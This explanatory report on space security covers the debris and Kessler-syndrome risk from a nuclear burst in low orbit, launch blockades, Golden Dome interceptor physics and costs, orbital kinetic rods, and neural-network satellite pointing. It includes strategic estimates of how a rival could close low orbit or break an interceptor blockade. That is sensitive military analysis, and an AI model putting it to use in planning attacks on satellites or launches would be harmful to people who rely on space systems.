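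Snyder and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the electrons to put a large fraction of satellites at risk but think a single burst might not fill enough of low orbit to disable them all. The electrons would gather in fairly narrow shells that some orbits cross constantly and others mostly miss. The outcome also depends on the bomb, where it explodes and how well each satellite is hardened, which operators rarely disclose. They estimate that the danger would last from weeks to years, a range that includes both Plumb's figure and Garretson's.

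Starfish Prime's effects surprised the people who planned it, so an attacker could hardly count on a particular result. But even the cautious estimate is very bad for large constellations. Starlink satellites cost about $2.2 million each to replace, and the direct X-rays could put more than $3 billion worth of them at risk, not counting any damage from electrons.

A burst in low orbit would do much less damage to satellites in higher orbits. It would have no significant effect on those in geostationary orbit, and GPS satellites, at around 20,000 km, would probably survive too. The armed forces would therefore keep most of their navigation and much of their missile warning but lose most of their imaging, since about 98% of remote-sensing satellites fly in low orbit. The DIA warns that a different burst could reach satellites in most other orbits, but the council's commentary says that a bomb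 detonated higher up would basically destroy only what was within a few kilometers.

### When debris makes more debris

The dead satellites would themselves be a hazard because they could no longer steer. Satellites already pass within a kilometer of each other about every 22 seconds. If their paths became random, about one in 10,000 of these passes would be within 10 meters, close enough for many to hit. That works out to one collision every two and a half days, consistent with Garretson's expectation of the first collisions within days.

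Each collision produces fragments that can cause further collisions. If collisions produce fragments faster than debris falls out of orbit, the process sustains itself. Engineers call this Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, who described it with a colleague in 1978. It could also begin without an attack, if operators launch too much and clean up too little.

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), from a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, describes the process with one equation:

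change in the number of objects per year = L − λN + βN²

N is the number of objects in orbit, L is how many are launched each year, λ is the share that comes down each year, and β measures how readily objects collide. The last term contains N² because doubling the number of objects doubles both the number that can be hit and each one's chance of being hit. Above N = λ/β, debris keeps growing even if all launches stop.

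Forethought uses a λ of 0.05 and a β of one in a million, which puts this point at 50,000 objects. Starting from 20,000 objects and adding 3,000 a year, the equation passes 200,000 after about 29 years. If λ is 0.12 instead, the number levels off near 35,000, so whether debris grows out of control depends heavily on how quickly operators dispose of old satellites. The equation exaggerates growth in the later stages, because satellites contain only so much material and small fragments are harder to hit. Forethought's "wild guess" is a 25% chance that the world lets debris grow out of control by 2100.

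Rao and Rondina (2022), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, added economic incentives. In their model, companies launch satellites until the expected profit falls to zero, and each ignores the risk its satellites add for the others. Growing danger makes launching less profitable, which usually prevents runaway debris growth unless pieces of debris also collide with each other. With such collisions, Kessler syndrome begins between 2040 and 2184 in the model, a wide range because little is known about how often they happen. Even a single planner who counted every cost might let it happen, because the early profits could outweigh the later losses.

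### Whether debris could stop rockets

Forethought mainly asks whether debris could prevent launches to destinations beyond Earth orbit. If it could, an actor could settle space first and then block others from following. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods.

The model treats the rocket as an object crossing a uniform cloud:

expected fatal hits = debris density × cross-section of the rocket × relative speed × time in the cloud

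The chance of getting through is e^(−expected fatal hits). The density of fatal fragments multiplied by their speed gives the flux, the number that cross each square meter every second. Forethought estimates the flux from how long satellites survive. It assumes that a typical satellite that cannot steer presents one square meter to the debris and would suffer a fatal hit once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. This gives roughly 10⁻¹¹ fatal fragments per square meter per second.

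The rocket has a cross-section of 100 m² and takes 500 seconds to cross a debris belt 1,000 km thick at 2 km/s. At 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per m² per second, its chance of a fatal hit is 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500, or 5 in 10 million.

A satellite faces a much greater risk than the rocket because it stays in the cloud. Over one year, a 1 m² satellite has about 630 times the rocket's exposure, even though the rocket has a hundred times the area. The table uses the same flux for both.

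| Debris risk compared with today | Rockets that get through | Average time until a satellite takes a fatal hit |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 99.99995% | about 3,200 years |
| 5,000 times | 99.8% | 8 months |
| 500,000 times | 78% | 2.3 days |
| 5 million times | 8% | under 6 hours |

Forethought chose 500,000 as a pessimistic figure for the aftermath of Kessler syndrome. At that level, low orbit would be useless for satellites, but a space program could still send rockets through it by building 28% more of them. The result depends heavily on this figure, and Forethought's range runs from 5,000 to 5 million. At the top of that range, a successful launch would take about 12 attempts, and the failed rockets would add to the debris.

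Forethought estimates that about a million tons of debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, would stop unshielded conventional launches. Everything now in orbit weighs nearly 15,000 tons. Payloads launched in 2024 weighed around 2,000 tons, and if that annual mass grew by 30% a year, the total launched since then would pass a million tons in about 19 years, though most of those satellites would presumably come down again or at least stay in one piece.

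Forethought's calculation contains two errors. The debris and the rocket approach each other at about 10 km/s, so the rocket sweeps through 5,000 km of debris in 500 seconds, but one of the methods uses only the belt's 1,000 km thickness. Correcting this makes each ton of debris five times as dangerous, so about 200,000 tons might have the effect the note attributes to a million. For deliberate release, the note also lists 58,000 tons, but its formula gives 580,000. With both corrections, that case requires about twice the mass the note lists. The calculation from mass also assumes that every hit is fatal, which probably matters more because it makes the estimate too low. Forethought thinks the real requirement could be 10 to 1,000 times higher.

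### Shielding, decay and detection

Shielding helps a rocket more than repeated attempts do. If a rocket would take an average of 100 fatal hits, no feasible number of launches would get one through. If shielding stops 99% of those hits, the average falls to one, and about 37% of launches succeed.

The usual debris shield is a thin outer sheet some distance from a thicker wall. The sheet shatters an incoming fragment, and the pieces spread out before they reach the wall. Forethought calculates that the wall would need 0.66 cm of aluminum, or about 10 tons for a whole Falcon 9, but this leaves out a factor for the fragment's mass. Including it gives about 13 tons. However, a Falcon 9 drops its first stage well below the debris, so only the upper part would need shielding. If the fragments did not shatter, the wall would have to be several times thicker.

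Forethought cites the International Space Station, which has survived for over 24 years, as evidence that protection works. It compares the station's area of about 2,000 m² with that of a 100 m² satellite, but its figure for debris flux assumes a 1 m² satellite. If the comparison uses 1 m² instead, the station should have suffered 5 to 48 fatal hits by now. The station's lower orbit, where debris is sparser, and its repairs and avoidance maneuvers explain some of the gap between that prediction and its survival. The rest suggests that shielding is very effective, that the flux figure is too high, or both.

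Air drag removes the smallest dangerous fragments from 500 km within days to months, so an actor that wanted to keep orbit closed would have to keep adding more. Debris at 900 km can stay in orbit for centuries. A reader of Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* objected that all debris in low orbit comes down within a human lifetime, which is too optimistic for the upper part of low orbit.

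No one could prepare such a blockade in secret either, because it would take many launches and companies inspect the payloads they carry. Other countries could attack the launch sites once they understood what was happening. Forethought concludes that debris is more useful for threatening satellites than for sealing off space, and sees no reason why an attacker would prefer it to other ways of doing worldwide damage.

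Debris would not disarm a nuclear rival either. A warhead exposes perhaps 1 m² to debris and spends around 25 minutes in space, which gives it about 3% of the rocket's exposure in the model. In a cloud that destroyed 22% of rockets, fewer than 1% of warheads would take a serious hit. But the attack would blind many of the satellites used to detect missile launches and verify arms control agreements. Forethought worries that this could make a first strike more tempting.

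### Who would be deterred

A nuclear burst is the more practical way to close low orbit, because a single payload might be enough. The weapon would also be hard to recognize before it was used. In May 2025, former US officials and people from the satellite industry war-gamed four scenarios for the American Foreign Policy Council's *Space Nuclear Weapons Analysis*. In the first, American sensors could not confirm that a suspicious satellite carried a bomb. In the second, Russia announced that it had a bomb in orbit and threatened to use it unless Washington met its demands. The participants found the threat credible and saw few ways for the United States to respond, according to Defense News' *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026). The last two scenarios ended in explosions, and the participants found no existing way to recover from either.

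A government might think such an attack makes sense if the military value of taking away its rival's satellites is greater than the value of its own satellites, which it would also lose, plus the harm from the punishment it expects.

B is fairly small for Russia because it has far fewer satellites than the United States and its navigation satellites fly far above low orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian military thinkers assume the Pentagon would use private constellations for targeting in any war. It also reports that these constellations and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, have encouraged Russia to invest in nuclear anti-satellite weapons. The better a constellation survives ordinary missiles, the more reason a weaker rival has to look for a weapon that works however many satellites there are.

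Deterring Russia would therefore depend mostly on fear of punishment. Destroying Russian satellites in return would achieve little, because the burst would already have ruined many of them. A nuclear strike on Russian territory would be a huge escalation after an attack that might have killed nobody directly, apart from any crews in orbit. Russia would also anger countries it needs. A speaker in CSIS's *Nukes in Space* noted that more than a hundred nations now have satellite activities. China has far more satellites to lose than Russia. These consequences probably deter an attack in peacetime, but they would matter less if Russia were losing a major war and American satellites were guiding the weapons used against it.

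China has more reason to hold back, and that reason is growing. By July 2026 its low-orbit satellites could photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes, according to the DIA assessment described in The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*. China would use those satellites to track American aircraft carriers in a war over Taiwan, and it would lose that ability if low orbit were closed.

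Garretson points out that any country with a nuclear bomb and a medium-sized missile could carry out such an attack, and that some would hardly suffer from it. North Korea, for example, has almost nothing in orbit, so it would mainly have to fear for its regime's survival and its relations with China.

However large a power's satellite fleet and however capable the AI that runs it, a much weaker rival with one nuclear weapon may be able to make low orbit unusable for both of them. This limits what the stronger side can gain from orbit. The rival is most likely to use the weapon this way when the stronger side is about to win. The stronger side could harden its satellites, put more of them in higher orbits and keep alternatives on the ground, but all of these would reduce its advantage. To keep low orbit usable, it would have to stop the warhead on the way up or disable it in space before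 it exploded.

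## Armed satellites that would close orbit to rivals alone

A nuclear burst in low orbit ruins the attacker's own satellites along with everyone else's, so a country with thousands of satellites would want a way to shut out only its rivals. In *Astropolitik* (2002), Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, argued that the United States should station weapons in low orbit and use them to decide who else could go there.

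### Dolman's plan

Dolman adapted older ideas about geography and power. The British geographer Halford Mackinder had argued that whoever held the middle of Eurasia could dominate the world. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan had argued that a navy could control trade by holding a few narrow passages. Dolman saw low orbit as such a passage, because every spacecraft has to go through it and getting there takes most of the energy for the trip. He thought a state that controlled low orbit would control everything beyond it and would therefore also dominate Earth.

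Dolman's plan begins with the United States leaving the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and announcing new rules under which states could claim and profit from territory in space. The country would then quickly seize low orbit with lasers or projectiles based there. These weapons would stop other states from deploying military satellites and destroy any ground sites from which a rival could attack American military satellites. Commercial traffic could continue under American supervision. He compared the arrangement to a police blockade of the world's spaceports.

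He claimed that this control would be benign. He reasoned that some state would probably dominate space eventually, and that it should be a liberal democracy whose government answers to its citizens. He also argued that if the United States acted while nobody could challenge it, other countries would see no point in competing and there would be no arms race in space.

But other governments would have to trust every future American president with this power, even when their interests conflicted with America's. A Chinese strategist who accepted Dolman's argument for moving first would conclude that China must either stop the United States from taking control of orbit or take control first.

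The comparison with a narrow passage is also weak, as *The Physics of Space Security* (2005) points out. The Strait of Gibraltar is about 14 km wide at its narrowest, so a few ships can watch it. A spherical shell 300 km above the ground has an area of about 559 million km², and the weapons guarding it can't stay in one place.

### The weapons announced in September 2026

On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces against hostile action. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgment so far that it operates offensive weapons in space. Meink said he had chosen the phrase carefully. According to *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026), he would not say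 what type of weapons they were, how many there were, when they were launched, or whether they had been tested.

The Space Force added only its definition of space control, which includes disrupting, degrading or destroying an enemy's space systems, with or without physical force, according to Outlook India's *US Air Force Admits Deploying Weapons In Orbit To Deter Rivals*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks such weapons, guessed that Meink meant jammers. In *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, she told Smith (2026) that Russia and China have jammers in orbit and that she assumes the United States does too.

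A jammer is much more effective close to its target, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A transmitter 10 km from a satellite in GEO reaches it with a signal about 13 million times stronger than the same transmitter would from the ground, 36,000 km away. The satellite's antenna points at the Earth and picks up much less from the side, which reduces this advantage but probably doesn't eliminate it.

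Jamming suits Dolman's purpose in one respect, because it makes no debris and so can silence a rival's satellite without endangering American ones. But it can't stop a launch, and the satellite works again once the jamming ends. A few jammers might interrupt a few important satellites during a battle, while keeping China's 1,607 active satellites silent would take a very large fleet.

Meink presented the announcement as a deterrent. Clayton Swope of CSIS doubted that such a vague statement could deter anyone, since China and Russia would need some idea of what the weapon can do and what would make the United States use it. Samson worried that both countries would cite the announcement to justify their own weapons, and that the United States has the most to lose from fighting in orbit. China's foreign ministry responded by urging Washington to stop preparing for war in space, the state newspaper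 Global Times reported in *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026).

### Golden Dome's interceptors

A blockade of launches would need something closer to the space-based interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile defense. President Trump ordered their development in January 2025. They would orbit the Earth until a missile rose nearby, then fly into it.

In April 2026 the Space Force announced prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in total for 12 companies. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes the program as a series of prize competitions. Companies that build interceptors for the middle of a missile's flight can win about $60 million for a ground test by the end of 2026. The first flight test, planned for 2027, is worth about $126 million,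 with $40 million extra for the fastest team. A second flight test follows in 2028, and in 2029 an interceptor has to shoot down a test target. The Space Force hopes to start buying interceptors in 2030.

Meink said in September that the program had gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year. At the end of November, officials dropped five companies from parts of the program after they performed poorly at the first milestone, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. They removed SpaceX and two others from the work on software to control the satellites, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group working on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware.

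The official price of the whole Golden Dome program is now $185 billion. Reuters' *US expands Golden Dome cost estimate to $185 billion* (2026) reports that its director, General Michael Guetlein, called the space-based interceptors the program's riskiest part because it is unclear whether the Pentagon can afford enough of them. By August, Golden Dome had committed 90% of its current funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The Pentagon has requested another $17.5 billion for fiscal year 2027, Responsible Statecraft reports. Guetlein warned that the effort would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

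### A hundred seconds to reach a missile

David Wright, who co-wrote the 2005 manual, has worked out what these interceptors would need to do in *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026). He considers a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes, as modern American and Russian long-range missiles do. The interceptor has to hit the missile during this boost phase, because afterward the warhead is already moving fast enough to reach its target, and the missile can release decoys that are very hard to tell from the warhead.

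Early-warning satellites need about 30 seconds to detect the launch, and the system needs 15 more to estimate where the missile is going. Wright allows 30 seconds for a decision. The interceptor must also strike at least 5 seconds before the engine burns out, which leaves 100 seconds for its flight. How far it gets depends on the speed its booster adds and on how quickly it accelerates:

reach = added speed × time − (added speed)² / (2 × acceleration)

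An interceptor that accelerates at 15 times the acceleration of gravity (0.147 km/s²) until it has added 6.6 km/s reaches about 510 km in 100 seconds. It has to carry the fuel to add that 6.6 km/s, which is nearly the speed a satellite needs to stay in orbit.

The part that hits the missile would weigh around 30 kg empty. It needs another 65 kg of propellant and tanks, because a missile under power can swerve and the interceptor has to follow. The booster has to push all 95 kg. The satellite also needs solar panels and a protective shell, which Wright assumes add 40% to the weight. The table gives his results for boost-phase interception, multiplied by 2,000 in the last column. The figures for 500 km allow for a small difference in altitude between interceptor and missile.

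| Horizontal reach | Decision time | Added speed | Mass per satellite | Mass of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 30 seconds | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg | 4,980 tons |
| 500 km | none | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg | 1,710 tons |
| 950 km | 30 seconds | impossible at this acceleration | – | – |
| 950 km | none | 9.9 km/s | 19,900 kg | 39,800 tons |

Even the lightest of these fleets would weigh nearly as much as all the payloads the world launched in 2024. Wright used these numbers to test Brilliant Swarms, Booz Allen's $25 billion proposal for 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each. The fueled kill vehicle alone would weigh more than one of those satellites, so he concluded that the system could not do what the company promised.

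Removing the decision time cuts the satellite's mass by about two-thirds. This is the clearest gain that faster software could bring, and Booz Allen's presenters suggested that AI tracking would let the interceptors fire very early. Wright doubts that firing so early is wise, even if it is possible. After 45 seconds the system has tracked the missile for only a short part of its flight, so it might waste an interceptor on a harmless rocket, and an interceptor fired on a poor estimate needs more fuel to correct its path. The system would also have to fire without a person's approval.

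### The absentee ratio for interceptors

Most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world when a missile goes up. For a weapon with a short reach, the absentee ratio is roughly the Earth's surface divided by the area that one weapon covers:

absentee ratio = 4πR² / (π × reach²) = (2R / reach)²

The Earth's radius, R, is 6,370 km, so an interceptor that can travel 480 km in the time available covers about 0.14% of the Earth, and about 700 must be in orbit for one to be within reach on average. With a reach of 950 km, the number falls to 180. Doubling the reach quarters the number of satellites needed, but the extra speed makes each one much heavier, as Wright's table shows.

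An average of one satellite in range still leaves gaps, and an enemy could time its launch for one of them. Wright spread 2,000 satellites over 20 near-polar orbits and calculated that each would need a reach of about 500 km to cover every launch point north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes nearly all of China and Iran. The ratio formula gives only 649 satellites for that reach. More are needed because the circles they cover must overlap to leave no gaps, and because the orbits bunch together near the poles, which creates extra coverage there.

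An enemy can overwhelm this arrangement by firing many missiles at once from one area. The interceptors over the rest of the world can't get there in 100 seconds, so a defense that needs 2,000 satellites to guarantee one shot needs about 20,000 to guarantee ten. At 2,490 kg each, those 20,000 satellites would weigh almost 50,000 tons. Grouping 2,000 satellites in fives would guarantee five shots, but with only 400 groups, each would need a reach of 950 km.

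Other estimates differ mainly in how long they assume the missile burns and how fast the interceptor flies. *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts* (2008) reports that an earlier study by the American Physical Society found that a defense against North Korea or Iran would need at least 1,600 interceptors for solid-fuel missiles and 700 for liquid-fuel ones, which burn longer. The society's 2025 study estimated that defending against ten solid-fuel missiles fired in quick succession would require around 16,000 interceptors.

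The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates program costs for Congress, used a lower number in May 2026. It assumed that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). An interceptor can engage a missile and still miss. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of a hit, firing one at each of ten missiles would stop all ten only 11% of the time. Firing two at each would raise this to 66% but require twice as many satellites.

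### What the interceptors would cost

CBO put the average cost of an interceptor satellite at $22 million, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The satellites have to fly low to be near the missiles, and the thin air there drags them down within about five years, so the Space Force would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. Over 20 years it would buy about 33,000 satellites to keep 7,800 in orbit, and with operating costs the total would be $743 billion. CBO estimated the cost of the whole of Golden Dome at $1.2 trillion.

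Guetlein says CBO is not estimating what he is building. He told lawmakers that outside groups multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and types of interceptors. These are fair objections to the price, and the kind of mass production that made Starlink cheap might lower it a lot. But Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, thinks CBO's total could be too low, because covering the whole country might take as many as 1,000 interceptors for each missile fired.

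A lower price would not change the absentee ratio. If a rival spent $1 billion on ten more missiles at $100 million each, the United States would need roughly 7,800 more interceptors to engage them, at a cost of $172 billion before any replacements. Even if interceptors became 100 times cheaper, the defender would still pay more than the attacker. CBO concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Armed satellites therefore seem very unlikely to free an actor from fear of a large nuclear arsenal.

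### Why space launchers are easier targets

A rocket carrying satellites is much like a rising missile as a target for an interceptor. Both have bright exhaust to aim at and a fragile body full of propellant. Garretson, of the American Foreign Policy Council, told Kratos, a company that sells space technology, that Golden Dome's usefulness for missile defense can't be separated from its potential use against other countries' space systems.

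The interceptor also has more time to reach a launcher. If the launcher takes eight minutes to reach orbit, 400 seconds remain after the same 75 seconds for detection, tracking and a decision, and the same 5-second margin at the end. In that time, the lighter 855 kg satellite in Wright's table, which adds 4.4 km/s, could send its interceptor about 1,690 km. It would cover about 1.8% of the Earth's surface, and the absentee ratio would fall to 57.

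With 300 such satellites, an average of about five would be within reach of any launch. The fleet would weigh about 260 tons and cost $6.6 billion at CBO's price per satellite. These figures are rough, because real launchers follow different paths and an interceptor flying for 400 seconds needs good tracking throughout. Still, such a fleet might be able to stop most launches, even though it would be far too small to stop a nuclear attack.

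The absentee ratio also matters less here because satellite launches usually come days or weeks apart. An interceptor on the wrong side of the Earth for one launch may be overhead for the next, whereas in a missile attack it would be useless. Costs also favor the blockade. At an 80% chance of a hit, destroying a launcher takes $27.5 million in interceptors, while a Falcon 9 with 24 Starlinks costs about $52 million on the estimates given earlier. A constellation is very hard to destroy once its satellites have spread out, but it is much more vulnerable while they are all on one rocket.

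Hitting a rocket before it reaches orbital speed also helps keep orbit usable, because most of the wreckage falls back to Earth. Interceptors could ram satellites already in orbit too, and CBO's 7,800 would outnumber active Chinese satellites almost five to one, but the fragments would stay up and threaten the attacker's own fleet. In 2002, when China had few satellites, an actor in Dolman's position could have kept it weak in space by stopping new ones. China now has a large fleet that would keep working for years even if it couldn't launch more.

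### How a rival would break the blockade

The blockade is weakest while it is being deployed. The first few dozen interceptors leave large gaps, and a rival can track them and launch when none is near. The rival can also destroy them before there are enough to protect one another, or put its own armed satellites into orbit. To prevent these responses, the United States would have to deploy the fleet very quickly or disguise its purpose. Missile defense would be the obvious disguise, so China and Russia have reason to treat Golden Dome as a possible blockade whatever the United States intends.

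Ground-launched weapons can still open a hole in a completed fleet. Wright points out that a rival could use cheap short-range missiles to destroy interceptors just before they pass over a launch site. In the example of 300 satellites, the rival would have to destroy about six to protect one launch, since the others would never come near enough. At the earlier figure of $25 million per kill for missiles that attack low satellites, this would cost the rival $150 million and the United States $132 million worth of satellites. The two sides' costs are therefore roughly equal, whereas an attacker shooting at Starlinks pays eleven times as much as the defender.

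The rival could also send several rockets through the hole together, which would spread the $150 million over many satellites. Or it could use up the interceptors by launching cheap boosters with nothing aboard, since the defense would have to fire before it could tell them from real ones. A decoy booster is worth launching if it costs less than the $27.5 million the defense spends to destroy it.

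Dolman proposed destroying such weapons on the ground, but any on trucks would be hard to find. Golden Dome's interceptors could not hit targets on the ground, because they are designed to work in space or the upper atmosphere. The United States would have to attack Chinese territory with aircraft and missiles, and would then be fighting the large war that control of orbit was supposed to make unnecessary.

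A government willing to shoot down a rival's rockets could bomb its launch pads too. There are few of them, they don't move, and large ones take a long time to rebuild. Against a country without nuclear weapons, this would probably be cheaper than keeping hundreds of armed satellites in orbit. But satellites can stop a rocket without hitting the rival's soil, which a government might hope would keep the conflict small. China could also attack American launch sites. Without replacements, the American interceptor fleet would shrink from age as well as from combat.

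The blockade looks most feasible against a country that launches rarely and has neither antisatellite missiles nor a nuclear weapon to explode in orbit, but such a country is not much of a rival. Against China, the blockade might delay new launches or make them more expensive, but China has several ways to get through that a better targeting program would not block. An AI that could build interceptors for a small fraction of today's price would help more, because it could fill gaps in the blockade as fast as China opened them. That advantage would last only while China lacked similar factories.

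### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation". Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers there.

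Article IV bans conventional weapons on the Moon but not in orbit, so countries may deploy orbital jammers, interceptors that ram their targets and metal rods that fall to Earth. Smith notes that little restricts what the United States puts in orbit beyond the ban on weapons of mass destruction and its own pledge not to conduct antisatellite tests that create debris.

Using those weapons in a blockade to shoot down other states' launchers would plainly violate Article I, which gives all states the freedom to use space, except in a case of self-defense. It is less clear whether a blockade would violate Article II. The United States could say that it was policing low orbit without claiming territory there. Most other governments would presumably reply that keeping everyone else out by force is a form of occupation.

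Dolman accepted that his plan was incompatible with the treaty, so the plan starts with the United States withdrawing, which requires one year's notice. No court or police force could then make the United States stop, but the notice would give China and Russia a year to prepare, just when the blockade would be easiest to break. An actor that planned to seize orbit by surprise would more likely stay in the treaty and violate it.

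### Striking the ground from orbit

Dolman also wanted weapons in orbit to hit targets on the Earth. The best-known idea is a heavy tungsten rod that needs no explosive because it falls so fast. Each kilogram carries an energy of

energy per kilogram = speed² / 2

At the orbital speed of 7.6 km/s, each kilogram of a rod has 29 million joules of kinetic energy, about seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT (4.2 million joules). Atmospheric drag removes some of it. A rod that lands at 3 km/s, as popular accounts often assume, delivers 4.5 million joules per kilogram, slightly more than TNT, and below 2.9 km/s it delivers less than TNT. A long, heavy rod on a steep path loses the least speed, but leaving orbit on a steep path takes more fuel.

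A rod 6.1 meters long and 30 cm thick, weighing about 8.3 tons, would release as much energy as 9 tons of TNT if it landed at 3 km/s. That is roughly the explosive in twenty large aircraft bombs. At 7 km/s, it would release as much energy as 49 tons of TNT, about 1/300 of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The rod concentrates its energy on a small spot, which might make it useful against bunkers. At these speeds, though, the rod wears away as it digs, and more speed adds little depth. A common approximation is

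depth = rod length × √(density of rod / density of rock)

For tungsten and ordinary rock, this gives about 17 meters. Iran's deepest missile tunnels would be safe from it.

Launching one rod at $1,500 per kilogram costs about $12.5 million. A single strike within about 45 minutes requires 48 rods in orbit, which would cost around $600 million to launch, whereas one missile on the ground would be enough. Hitting one target with ten rods in the same time would require 480 in orbit and cost $6 billion to launch, not counting the rods, their engines or their guidance.

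If Starship makes launches 100 times cheaper, putting 48 rods in orbit would cost only about $6 million. Rods might then compete with missiles for attacks on buildings and runways. They would still be a poor weapon against mobile launchers, because a truck at 60 km/h can drive 45 km before a rod arrives.

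## Satellites that maneuver and defend themselves without operators

Removing the 30 seconds that Wright allowed for a decision made his interceptor satellites about two-thirds lighter. Other military satellites might also benefit from acting without operators, because they have to avoid, inspect and perhaps fight rival spacecraft, and an enemy can jam their radio link to the ground. In public demonstrations so far, neural networks have done only the easiest part of this job.

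### A neural network that points a satellite

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a cubesat, a small satellite built from 10 cm cubes. AFRL (2026) reports that engineers uploaded the network to the satellite in orbit. Within one lap of the Earth, the network turned the satellite toward its objective and avoided hazardous conditions without human intervention. The laboratory's account gives no accuracy figures.

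Two safety systems flew with it. A watchdog detects when the network is entering situations that nobody has verified, so that a backup can take over. A guardrail intervenes when the satellite nears a preset limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", showing how they would have responded while the network stayed in control. The flight therefore did not test whether they could take over in time.

German researchers had done something similar about nine months before the announcement. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe how they trained a network on the ground and used it to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. InnoCube turns by means of three small motor-driven wheels. When a wheel spins up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other:

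turning rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia / satellite's moment of inertia

The moment of inertia measures how hard an object is to turn. With InnoCube's values, a wheel spinning at 1,000 revolutions per minute turns the satellite at about 8 degrees a second.

An ordinary controller works out the wheel commands from a fixed formula. It measures how far the satellite is from the desired orientation and how fast it is turning, and multiplies each by a number that an engineer has chosen. In reinforcement learning, a network finds its own rule by trial and error. Every simulated second, Djebko and colleagues' network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the turning rate and the wheel speeds, and returns a command for each wheel. The simulator works out how the satellite moves and gives the network a score:

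reward = pointing score − turning rate − 0.1 × pointing error

The pointing score is high within about 1 degree of the target, lower while the satellite is approaching it, and negative when the satellite turns away. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the network to make actions that scored better than expected more likely. The first round of training for the wheels took 500 million steps, equal to about 16 years of flight. The finished network runs on a 40-megahertz chip and has about 11,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model.

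A network trained this way can fail when the real satellite differs from the simulated one. The team therefore varied the simulation constantly, for example by changing the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and adding sensor noise measured in a vacuum chamber. But InnoCube turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it, and the team had to use onboard coils to cancel most of the effect.

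On October 30, 2025, the network brought InnoCube within 1 degree of the desired orientation in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four minutes. A "safety cage" around the network limited the wheel speeds and would have shut the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees a second. The satellite tracked its orientation only with gyroscopes, so the test shows how well it turned relative to its starting position, but not exactly where it pointed.

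### Why pointing is far from choosing a target

Satellite pointing suits reinforcement learning because there is one right answer, the physics is easy to simulate, and a bad move lowers the score within a second. To train a network to recognize an attack, engineers would need many correctly labeled examples of hostile and harmless approaches. Few real examples exist, and experts disagree about the intent behind them. Mistakes in responding to an attack are also harder to reverse, since a pointing error usually wastes a few minutes but a shot can't be undone.

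Reaction wheels turn a satellite around its own center but can't change its orbit, so even a perfect pointing controller could not make it dodge a missile or follow another spacecraft.

Whitney and Melville (2025) developed a learning agent that reads a summary of a cubesat's condition and picks a general command, such as turning the solar panels toward the Sun. Simpler programs then carry it out. Picking commands is closer to an operator's work than carrying them out, but the choices in their example are housekeeping. Choosing a target would also require judging what another government intends.

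### Dogfights that take days

General Michael Guetlein, who now directs Golden Dome, said in March 2025 that China had practiced "dogfighting" in space. *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says* (Albon, 2025) cites a spokesperson who said that the demonstration took place in 2024 and involved five Chinese satellites moving close to one another in a coordinated way. Satellites can't make the split-second turns that the word "dogfighting" suggests.

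A satellite that wants to catch another one ahead of it in the same orbit has to slow down. It then drops into a lower orbit, where a lap takes less time, and gains ground on every lap:

distance gained per lap = 3 × change in speed × time per lap

At an altitude of about 545 km, a satellite that changes its speed by 1 m/s can gain about 17 km on its target per orbit. At that rate, closing a 400 km gap takes 23 orbits, or a day and a half. The satellite can close the gap sooner by using more fuel, but it then also needs more fuel to stop beside its target.

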